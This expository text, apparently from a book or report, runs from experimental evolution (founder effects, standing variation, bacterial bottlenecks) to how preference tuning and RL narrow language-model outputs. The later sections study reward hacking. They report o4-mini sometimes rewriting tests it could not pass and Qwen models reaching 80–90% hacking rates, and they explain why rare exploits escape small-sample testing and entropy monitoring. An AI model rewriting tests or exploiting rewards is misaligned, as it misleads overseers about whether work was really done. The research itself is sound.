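They also split off sublines after 16 generations and reduced the number of parents from 40 pairs to 10. The sublines fell behind at once, which they took as evidence that useful alleles were still rare. James suggested instead that only genes of small effect were still varying. Suppose a useful allele has already reached a frequency of 80%. If selection is strong relative to drift, the allele will almost certainly take over, but with a quarter as many parents the chance could fall to 92%, which cuts the expected further gain by almost 40%. A late bottleneck can therefore slow a population's progress even when it has no rare useful alleles left.

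With larger populations, selection can carry a trait far outside its original range. In *Long-term selection for a quantitative character in large replicate populations*, Yoo (1980) selected six fruit-fly lines for more bristles over 86–89 generations, with 50 pairs of parents per line. The lines kept responding for at least 75 generations, and the total response was 51 times that of the first generation, or more than 36 additive genetic standard deviations. No fly in the starting population could have had nearly that many bristles. Recombination among the founders' alleles could produce such flies, and new mutations may also have contributed over so many generations.

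### Waiting for a mutation

Standing variation is variation present before selection begins. Barrett and Schluter (2008), in *Adaptation from standing genetic variation*, give two reasons why it should allow faster adaptation than new mutation. The useful alleles are available immediately, and they usually begin at a higher frequency, so drift is less likely to eliminate them.

The size of the second advantage follows from a formula for the chance that an additive allele at frequency x eventually takes over:

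(1 − e^(−2Nsx)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

An allele's chance of taking over a population depends partly on how common it is at the start and on s, the fitness difference between individuals with two copies of it and those with none. In a population of 25,000, a new mutation begins as one copy among 50,000. If s is 0.001, the new mutation has a 0.1% chance of taking over, while an allele with the same benefit that starts at a frequency of 1% has a 39% chance. If s is 0.1, the new mutation's chance is 9.5% and the more common allele's is nearly 100%. Being already present in the population therefore raises an allele's chance by a larger factor when its benefit is small.

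Hermisson and Pennings (2005), in *Soft sweeps*, used a fuller model and also found that adaptation is more likely to come from standing variation than from new mutations when the advantage is weak. The same is true when the advantage and the mutation rate are both high. Frequent mutation can keep several copies of an allele in circulation before conditions change, and selection then spreads more than one of them, which is called a "soft sweep".

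Researchers dispute how often this happens in nature, because they usually have to infer it from the DNA of living individuals. *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II* (Harris, Sackman and Jensen, 2018) re-examined three studies that had found soft sweeps to be widespread in humans, fruit flies and HIV. In simulations, those studies' methods often identified soft sweeps where there had been a single-copy sweep or no selection.

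Breeding experiments offer firmer evidence because researchers know what selection was applied. In the Virginia chicken lines, bred for high or low body weight, *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* identified 16 genome regions that had responded to selection. Together, these regions would account for 86% of the additive variance in the founding population. That estimate depends on assumed starting allele frequencies, because nobody had kept samples from before generation 40.

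Standing variation can also be invisible. Barrett and Schluter describe pale mice on Florida's coastal dunes and islands, which have darker relatives on the mainland. Two genes, *Agouti* and *Mc1r*, control most of the colour difference. Mice with two copies of the dark *Agouti* allele are fully pigmented whichever *Mc1r* alleles they carry. A pale *Mc1r* allele could therefore persist on the mainland, undetected by a survey of coat colour, until *Agouti* changed.

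### Correlated traits and the direction of change

When traits vary together, Lande's equation predicts that a population will at first change most readily along the combination of traits with the most additive variance, even if selection favours a somewhat different direction.

Schluter (1996), in *Adaptive radiation along genetic lines of least resistance*, looked for this bias among species. He measured five traits in 67 families of threespine stickleback and found that one combination of traits accounted for 71% of the total additive genetic variance. Fish at one end of this combination had narrow mouths and many long gill rakers, the comb-like structures that filter food. Populations differed from one another in a direction 18° from this combination, compared with an average of 68° for a random direction. After he added published data on finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice, the mean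 angle across 23 comparisons was 35°. Species that diverged at a large angle also diverged less.

Schluter estimated that the bias lasts at least four million years. It seemed to weaken with time, but the trend was not statistically significant. Such comparisons cannot prove that the variation caused the direction of evolution. The same natural selection may have shaped both the variation within species and the differences between them, and interbreeding could have had a similar effect.

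An experiment can answer questions that a comparison leaves open, because the experimenter chooses the direction of selection. In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) used the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*, whose wings have several round eyespots. They selected for the size of a pair of eyespots in one experiment and for their colour, meaning the relative widths of the black and gold rings, in another. Some lines were selected to change both eyespots in the same direction, and others to change them in opposite directions. Each experiment had two replicate lines for each of the four directions, and selection lasted ten generations.

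Before selection, size and colour had similar genetic correlations between the two eyespots (0.58 and 0.68), and both traits varied substantially in every direction. When both eyespots were selected in the same direction, size changed by about 4–6 standard deviations and colour by about 2–3. When they were selected in opposite directions, size changed just as quickly and reached combinations absent from the starting population, but colour hardly changed. Its response per unit of selection was about a sixth as large as in the lines selected in the same direction.

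Allen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the wing develops. Each eyespot has its own organizing centre, and the strength of that centre's signal largely determines the eyespot's size. Colour depends on how the surrounding tissue reacts to the signal, and the whole wing may share that reaction. They support this with an experiment in which they pierced developing wings to create extra eyespots in new places. These eyespots were blacker in lines selected for black and more golden in lines selected for gold, although selection had never acted at those positions.

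The starting correlations partly predicted this difference between colour and size. If the two eyespots vary equally, the correlations imply that selecting in opposed directions should work about half as well as selecting in the same direction for colour, and about 84% as well for size. If the colour correlation were one standard error higher, at 0.83, the prediction for colour would drop to 23%, close to the observed one-sixth. Imprecise measurement may therefore explain part of the gap between the predicted and observed results for colour. Allen and colleagues also acknowledge that rare alleles for uncoupling size may have been present by chance while similar alleles for colour were missing.

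### Bottlenecks and antibiotic resistance

Experiments with bacteria can include many more replicates. Researchers usually start them from a single clone, so most of the variation arises by mutation during the experiment. The population goes through a bottleneck each time researchers transfer a small sample to fresh medium. These experiments therefore test the effects of repeated losses of variation more than the effects of differences among founders.

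Mahrt and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental data for Pseudomonas aeruginosa from experimental evolution under different bottleneck sizes*, varied both the number of cells transferred (the bottleneck size) and the strength of the antibiotic. High resistance evolved under strong antibiotic pressure with mild bottlenecks, as expected, but also under weak pressure with severe bottlenecks. With weak pressure and mild bottlenecks, fast-growing variants with little resistance spread instead. In that case, greater variation did not lead to more resistance because it included these better competitors.

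*Divergent evolution peaks under intermediate population bottlenecks during bacterial experimental evolution* studied hundreds of populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and found that bottlenecks slowed adaptation. They also strongly affected which genes provided resistance, though they did not change how often populations evolved in parallel across the genome as a whole. The paper reports that populations diverged most at intermediate bottlenecks, which resembles James's result for founders.

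Population size also affects which kind of mutation spreads. Bacteria reproduce without sex, so useful mutations in two different cells cannot easily combine, and the two cells' descendants compete, which is called clonal interference. In a small population, the first useful mutation may spread before a better one appears, which favours types of mutation that occur often. A large population is more likely to contain several useful mutations at once, and the most beneficial tends to outcompete the others.

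An experiment with 96 populations of *Escherichia coli* fits this account. According to the science news service idw, the researchers raised the dose of the antibiotic cefotaxime over 500 generations in populations of either 2 million or 200 million cells. The large populations became significantly more resistant, mostly through changes to single letters of DNA, while the small ones more often duplicated or deleted stretches of the genome.

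### Adaptation, chance and history

In *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995), Michael Travisano and colleagues tested whether populations with different pasts end up alike when they face the same conditions. They took one clone from each of 12 *E. coli* populations that had lived on glucose for 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew all 36 on another sugar, maltose, for 1,000 generations.

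The design separates the effects of adaptation, chance and history. A change in the overall average reflects adaptation (or, for a trait not under selection, a shared side effect). Differences among populations from the same clone reflect chance, and differences among clones reflect history. The clones initially differed widely in fitness on maltose, but by the end selection had largely erased those differences, because the clones that started least fit improved most. Cell size, which was only weakly connected to fitness, depended more on history and chance.

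Jason Kolbe and colleagues found a similar mixture outside the laboratory, in *Founder Effects Persist Despite Adaptive Differentiation* (2012). They took brown anole lizards from a larger island with thicker perches and released one randomly chosen pair on each of seven small Bahamian islands that a hurricane had cleared. Over the next few years, the lizards' hind legs became shorter, which suits the narrow perches there, but populations whose founders had longer legs still had longer legs than the others. Some of the change may not have been genetic, because growing up on thin perches can itself shorten this species' legs. Four years is also brief compared with 1,000 bacterial generations, so the populations might still converge.

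Neutral differences, which selection does not act on, can last much longer. In simulations of water fleas and similar animals, *Founder effects drive the genetic structure of passively dispersed aquatic invertebrates* found that the number of founders still affected the genetic differences between populations after 4,000 sexual generations.

A population's history can also determine whether a new ability evolves at all. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment began in 1988 with 12 nearly identical populations of *E. coli*. Their medium contained glucose and also citrate, which this species normally cannot use when oxygen is present. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (2008) that one population had begun to use citrate by about generation 31,500. The other 11 had not, though billions of mutations had occurred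 in each.

To learn whether citrate use was a rare accident or depended on earlier changes, researchers revived frozen cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells from clones of the first 15,000 generations. Later clones produced them significantly more often. An earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had evidently made the final step more likely.

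*E. coli* can evolve to grow on citrate more readily than Lenski's experiment suggests. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected ordinary *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate and obtained 46 independent mutants, some within 12 generations. In Lenski's experiment, the bacteria received glucose every day, and the first weak citrate users gained little. How severely a missing variant limits adaptation may therefore depend on the selection regime.

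### Predictions that could fail

These experiments support several predictions about populations under selection. The first two concern speed, and the rest concern where selection leads.

- If effects are additive, populations from n random founders will respond more slowly at first by a fraction of about 1/(2n). The prediction fails if, over many replicates, populations from a single pair keep up with those from 40 founders. The housefly results suggest that it will fail for traits with strongly recessive effects.
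- A bottleneck will delay an adaptation far more if it depends on a rare variant than if it depends on a common one, unless mutation soon restores the variant. A count of that variant before selection should therefore forecast its spread better than total variance does. Equally good forecasts from variance would count against this.
- Replicates will disagree most about which variant takes over when roughly half of them receive the decisive one. A steady rise or fall in disagreement as bottlenecks become more severe would contradict this.
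- When two traits start with the same correlation, opposed selection will separate them more easily if different mechanisms control them. A trait with a single shared control that separated just as fast would be a counterexample.
- Under long and strong selection, populations with different founders will converge in fitness while still differing in traits that matter little to it. Large fitness gaps that persist would refute this, and the citrate users show that one population can gain an ability its rivals lack for thousands of generations.

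## How preference tuning narrows a model's outputs

In theory, preference tuning multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on how much raters like it, so we can predict which responses should become rare.

### The policy that tuning aims for

RLHF normally uses the KL penalty described earlier, with the model before preference tuning as the reference policy π_ref. For a policy π, the objective is

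E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for response y, and β is the strength of the penalty, earlier written λ. The best policy has the same form as before:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof is short. Written in terms of π*, the objective equals β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*.

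If one response scores one point higher than another, tuning multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^(1/β). That factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A large β therefore keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small β moves nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring response, even if its lead is slight.

DPO has the same optimum. Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, so the policy implies a reward for every response. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict which response in each pair the raters chose.

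Two responses with equal reward keep their original ratio whatever β is, as in the replicator equation. If raters cared only about quality, tuning would remove poor answers and keep the variety among equally good ones.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour familiar text, as psychological research on fluency and repeated exposure would suggest. They use a response's probability under the base model as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

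r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + noise

where r_true is the response's real usefulness. Leaving out the noise, the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, γ is above 1, and tuning narrows the policy even among equally useful responses.

Suppose three such responses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their total of 0.38 gives new probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A fourth response that began at 0.001 falls to about 0.0000026, a roughly 380-fold drop. With γ at 1.5, it would fall about 19-fold.

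Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, using 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and the same correctness rating. On average, raters found the response with the higher base-model probability more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

The sign of α is more certain than its size. Pairs matched on correctness can still differ in other ways, so part of the preference may be for clearer writing. The estimates use log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so 0.57 cannot be substituted directly into the expression for γ.

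The exponent γ applies to the probability of each individual text. Suppose a policy uses two equally useful strategies half the time each, always writing the first in the same words and the second in one of 1,000 equally likely wordings. With γ at 2, the second strategy's share falls from 50% to 0.1%. A boilerplate exploit could similarly gain share over honest solutions that take many forms.

### Where the diversity goes

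In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made responses more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts (recounted in Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). Developers have since released checkpoints from each stage of training, so researchers can see where diversity is lost.

Karouzos and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks, drawing 16 responses per prompt. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 continue poems. Both studies turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the distance between pairs of embeddings. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested Zephyr, a tuned version of Mistral 7B. Liu sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and counted the questions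 on which all ten fell into one cluster.

| Model | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B | Diversity of poems | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think | Diversity relative to base | 100% | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Diversity relative to base | 100% | 62% | 39% |
| Zephyr | Questions with a single cluster of answers | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |

In the first three rows, supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity than DPO did. The two Olmo models went through the same kinds of training with different data. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two teacher models. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity and left more for DPO to remove. On a few math and code tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity.

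*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) also found a decline in diversity at every stage in the older OLMo 2 7B, using a measure that does not rely on embeddings. The decline isn't universal, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they are meant to match.

Liu attributes most of Zephyr's diversity loss to DPO, but found almost no loss from DPO in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, whose answers formed a single cluster on only 0.5% of questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the larger Tulu 3 lost three-quarters of its diversity on poems. The studies differ in model size, task and measure, so knowing the training recipe is not enough to predict how much narrowing a given test will show.

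Measures of wording can entirely miss a loss of output diversity. On creative-writing prompts, the Think model's variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Zephyr's token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, about two-thirds of the base model's value.

A base model's answers often vary because many of them are wrong, so tuning removes some diversity by removing errors. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only correct responses. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the diversity loss remained, and on math 57–64% did. On two coding benchmarks, 38% and less than 10% remained, though the Think model's correct solutions were still more uniform in program structure than the base model's.

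### Better accuracy, fewer solvable problems

A model can become more accurate on average while losing the ability to solve some problems. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on 30,000 reworded math problems for ten epochs. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early. The Gemma model's solutions to a problem converged on one answer and one line of reasoning.

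The explanation is how success is spread across problems. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems, its average pass@1 is 0.5 and its average pass@8 is 0.996. If it always solves one and never solves the other, both averages are 0.5. On the problem it never solves, reinforcement learning would have no honest success to reward, so only an exploit could earn reward.

Dang and colleagues recovered most of the lost pass@k by averaging the final model's weights with those saved after the first pass through the training data. Reinforcement learning from the averaged model reached higher accuracy with less data. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a broad set of 114,000 reasoning examples, pass@16 and pass@32 still improved, but more slowly, so the steep declines may be typical of small models trained repeatedly on narrow data.

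### Do different models converge?

If models from different developers give the same answers, findings about one starting policy might carry over to others. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's responses to one request exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

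Those figures need a baseline, because any two answers to the same request have something in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20–32% of response pairs expressing different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction. Neither study shows how much of that convergence comes from preference tuning, because both compared finished models with one another.

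Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and other comparisons included a pickpocket and a glacier. Much of this variety came from responses that listed several metaphors. Among responses that gave only one, 85.1% used a river.

### When DPO improves the best responses

A narrower policy can still be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Thomson Reuters built from open Qwen models. Before reinforcement learning, the developers ran two stages of DPO and measured reward@k, the expected highest reward among k sampled responses. The test prompts, which neither stage had included, covered summarization, professional queries, citation quality in research reports, and questions about the model's identity. The DPO checkpoint scored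 higher than its initialization in all four groups, at every k they tested.

Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO had not collapsed the policy onto a narrow set of responses. Their result supports only the weaker claim that the model could still produce good responses. If rewards were spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 before tuning and from 0.7 to 0.9 afterwards, the expected best reward among 16 samples would rise from 0.75 to 0.89, even though the range had shrunk to a quarter of its width. Exploits can also raise reward@k, just as they can raise pass@k.

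This was also an unusual form of DPO, because the starting model had already gone through another developer's post-training and the loss included an extra term that rewarded the model for imitating the chosen responses. The ordinary DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so both can become less likely. If the chosen response falls from 2% to 1% and the rejected one from 2% to 0.1%, the loss improves, but 2.9% of the probability has moved to responses that no rater compared, some of which could be exploits. The extra term counteracts this by keeping the chosen response likely.

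### Rare or unreachable

The formula for π* gives a response zero probability only if the reference policy does. But tuning can make a response so rare that a training run will almost certainly never sample it. Whether a response is reachable therefore depends on the run's length as well as the policy.

A few hundred samples reveal little about this. The table compares a test of 300 responses with the earlier example of a 76,800-response run, assuming that training does not change the exploit's probability.

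| Exploit's probability | Chance that 300 samples contain none | Expected number in 76,800 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 768 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 77 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1 billion | almost 100% | 0.0001 |

If a tester finds no exploits in 300 samples, the chance of an exploit in each sample is unlikely to be above 1%. But the tester can barely distinguish, from this result, an exploit that would appear 77 times in the run from one that would never appear. The tester would need about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 exploit.

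Sampling settings can also hide exploits. Several of the studies above used top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. If the usual next token has a probability of 0.96 and an exploit needs a different token, the exploit will never appear in the test. A training run that samples from the full distribution could still find it.

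Temperature, which controls how evenly a model samples among tokens, can matter just as much. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among options and got the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the log-probability gap between options exceeded 14 nats. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 14 nats makes the less likely option about 1.2 million times rarer, so its expected number of appearances in 76,800 such choices is 0.06. Doubling the temperature halves the gap and raises that number to about 70, but makes longer text less coherent.

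A different prompt can bring back responses that seemed lost. Zhang and colleagues asked Tulu 3 for several poem continuations at once, with a probability for each. After DPO, this recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% when they asked for one at a time. Karouzos and colleagues recovered almost no diversity by making the Think model answer without its usual reasoning, but the two changes are different, so the results need not conflict. Reward hacking depends on how often an exploit appears in response to the training prompts, and eliciting it with another prompt does not show how often that happens.

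### Exploits and unusual honest solutions

The formula does not imply that tuning generally suppresses exploits more than honest solutions. Suppose an exploit and an unusual honest solution both start with probability 0.001. If raters like them equally, typicality bias reduces both by the same factor. If raters spot the exploit and score it one point lower, its probability falls a further 7.4-fold relative to the honest solution when β is 0.5. If they mistake the exploit for careful work because it includes a test, it gains relative to the honest solution. When the comparisons contain no such programs, the effect depends on how the model generalizes from other examples.

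None of these studies counted both exploits and unusual honest solutions in the same model before and after preference tuning. The closest evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who compared correct responses and found that post-training narrows the range of honest solutions. They also found that on one coding benchmark, more than 90% of the lost diversity came from removing incorrect programs. Most incorrect programs are ordinary failures, though, so having fewer of them need not mean fewer exploits.

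*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates of 0.4–0.8% in DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, and 12–16% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero both lacked the earlier tuning and had extensive reinforcement learning, so this comparison cannot show whether tuning suppresses exploits.

Supervised fine-tuning can also introduce exploits. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes rewrote the test when it could not solve the problem. They kept every solution that passed, as is common practice, so about 1.2% of the examples were hacks. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, then reached hacking rates of 80–90% during training, though neither learned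 to hack without the fine-tuning.

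## How output diversity falls during reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning and preference tuning determine how varied a policy is when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning then usually narrows the policy further, so an exploit not found early may become harder to find later. Researchers have studied this narrowing by measuring success on math and programming tasks, but they have not counted exploits. Their explanation of how probabilities shift should also apply to exploits, because the update depends only on proxy reward. However, their accuracy results do not show how much a policy will hack.

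### Why rewarding likely responses narrows a policy

Suppose again that each behaviour i has its own logit η_i and probability p_i. The policy's entropy is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i. Small changes dη_i in the logits change each probability by dp_i = p_i(dη_i − E(dη)), so

dH = −Σ dp_i ln p_i − Σ dp_i = −Cov(ln p, dη)

The second sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. Under the natural gradient, each logit rises at a rate equal to the behaviour's advantage A, which here means its reward minus the average reward. This gives

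dH/dt = −Cov(ln p, A)

which is the Price equation for the trait −ln p.

Entropy falls if likelier behaviours tend to have higher advantages, and rises if rarer ones do. Three behaviours with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% have an entropy of 0.80 nats. If only the most common one earns a reward of 1, entropy falls at a rate of 0.31, but if only the rarest one does, entropy rises at a rate of 0.15. When a single behaviour earns reward, entropy falls only if its probability is above e^(−H), where H is the current entropy. In this example, that threshold is 45%.

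When a rare exploit earns reward, the policy's outputs become more varied at first and less varied only once the exploit is common. Falling entropy is therefore a poor early warning of reward hacking.

Ordinary gradient ascent also multiplies each advantage by the behaviour's probability, so the covariance becomes Cov(ln p, pA). Suppose two correct solutions have probabilities of 50% and 10%, and everything else fails. Both have an advantage of 0.4, but the common solution's logit rises five times as fast, so correct solutions become less varied even though they earn the same reward. *CGL* (2026), which derives the same update for GRPO, calls this the Matthew effect.

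In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the formula while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, counting each whole response as one behaviour. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and roughly tracked the loss of entropy. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's most likely responses were more often correct.

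The formula has fit some later tests better than others. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found only weak rank correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy from one step to the next. The paper suggests that the derivation assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used in practice. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared successive checkpoints instead, and found that the formula predicted the correct sign of the entropy change in 42 of 44 intervals, with a median error of 12.7%. Noise in single steps may explain part of the difference, since it would average out over longer intervals. The 44 intervals also came only from runs that had not failed, so the fit could be worse when training breaks down.

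### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and programming. Without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, entropy fell towards zero in every run. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Accuracy on test problems, R, followed entropy closely:

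R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.75, a fall in entropy from 0.6 to 0.1 nats raises accuracy from 20% to 42%. A further fall to zero adds only three percentage points, bringing accuracy to its maximum of b − a, or 45%.

A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. In Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO and two other algorithms produced the same curve.

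This law describes how one model changes during one run. The ceiling does not depend on the starting entropy, so the law does not imply that a more varied starting policy would end up more accurate, though a different starting policy could have a different a and b. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relationship is not universal, because other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models and with off-policy training data. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same form from theory, but only by assuming that the ideal policy always succeeds and that the learning rate shrinks exponentially.

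Entropy can also rise out of control. When Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus, weights of 0.001 or less made little difference, but a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode. According to *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a model writes meaningless text after such an explosion. Entropy also surged repeatedly in the multi-turn tasks that Li, Im and Li studied in 2026. High entropy late in a run may therefore mean that the model is losing coherence rather than exploring.

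### When fine-tuning goes on too long

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested how the length of supervised fine-tuning affects later reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, saving checkpoints after different numbers of epochs (passes through the data). They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, using groups of eight responses, no KL penalty, and a reward only for passing every unit test.

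The table gives averages over three random seeds on the same 40 test problems. Entropy covers only the first token of the response. The peak is the best result from evaluations run every 50 steps with 20 samples per problem. The last column uses 128 samples.

| Model | Epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Peak pass@10 during RL | Pass@10 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
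| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 → 0.597 |
| Qwen | 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 → 0.643 |
| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 → 0.594 |
| Qwen | 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 → 0.566 |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 → 0.553 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.399 | 0.351 | 0.861 | 0.838 → 0.841 |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.891 | 0.860 → 0.884 |
| DeepSeek | 3.8 | 0.285 | 0.413 | 0.881 | 0.852 → 0.870 |
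| DeepSeek | 5.8 | 0.185 | 0.413 | 0.888 | 0.854 → 0.875 |

In Qwen, the checkpoint fine-tuned longest had the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning but the lowest peak pass@10 during it. A developer who chose the most accurate checkpoint would therefore have chosen the worst starting policy by peak pass@10. This reversal did not occur in DeepSeek.

The size of the effect in Qwen is uncertain. With 128 samples per problem, the gap between the shortest and longest fine-tuning shrank from 0.325 to 0.044, and every Qwen checkpoint did worse after reinforcement learning than before.

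Aphale and Liu explain the inversion through reward variance. If each response passes with probability p, the expected variance of a pass-or-fail reward within a group of g responses is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

Let p be the pass rate and s the share of a group of g samples that passes. The group's variance is s(1 − s), and s has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/g, so the average of s(1 − s) is p − p² − p(1 − p)/g. In groups of eight, if p is below 0.083, more than half of all groups have identical rewards, and the policy learns nothing from them. In one run from the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint, pass@1 fell to 0.085 by step 50 and to 0.020 by step 200, at which point 85% of groups would have identical rewards. The DeepSeek checkpoints all started with pass rates at least four times the 0.083 threshold.

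This explains why learning would stall, but not why pass@1 fell from 0.187. Higher reward variance before training also predicted a lower peak pass@10, the opposite of what one might expect. Over the 15 Qwen runs, the rank correlation was −0.75, compared with +0.69 for entropy. At these low pass rates, variance rises with accuracy, and the more accurate checkpoints did worse.

Aphale and Liu propose a low-compute screen that treats a checkpoint as risky if its entropy is below 0.18 nats. With entropies from one seed, the screen flags the Qwen checkpoints at 1.9, 2.9 and 5.8 epochs. It misses the checkpoint at 3.8 epochs, which had the second-lowest peak, and flags the one at 1.9 epochs even though it had the highest pass@10 after training. Based on average entropy, every DeepSeek checkpoint passes, the last one narrowly. Aphale and Liu calibrated the cutoff on Qwen and do not present it as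 a general threshold.

Aphale and Liu also tried two ways to rescue the 5.8-epoch Qwen checkpoint, with one seed each. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 lowered peak pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461. Label smoothing, which trains the model to spread a little probability over its whole vocabulary, raised pass@1 before reinforcement learning to 0.600, but peak pass@10 was only 0.214. That checkpoint had the highest entropy in the study, and at a pass rate of 0.6 the formula gives a reward variance of 0.21, as high as in DeepSeek, so neither low entropy nor low reward variance can explain why it failed. Aphale and Liu did not test whether methods that control entropy during reinforcement learning would have helped.

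Other collapsed policies have recovered. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes models that first trained on rewards based on their own output probabilities and then switched to GRPO. With one of these rewards, entropy fell from about 0.8 at step 50 to 0.13 at step 105. After 40 steps of GRPO, peak accuracy was 0.146 from the step-50 checkpoint and 0.142 from the step-105 checkpoint.

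### A precise start can beat a varied one

Lower entropy at the start can even help. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, changed the pretraining loss so that models put more or less probability on the correct next token. The models ended up about equally good at predicting text, but with different entropies. After further training on reasoning-heavy text, each went through 1,000 steps of GRPO on math problems. These are the averages over six benchmarks:

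| Model size | Pretraining | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | Low entropy | 16.2% | 50.8% |
| 10 billion | Standard | 14.4% | 47.5% |
| 10 billion | High entropy | 14.5% | 49.6% |
| 20 billion | Low entropy | 36.1% | 67.5% |
| 20 billion | Standard | 34.8% | 65.6% |
| 20 billion | High entropy | 32.4% | 68.0% |

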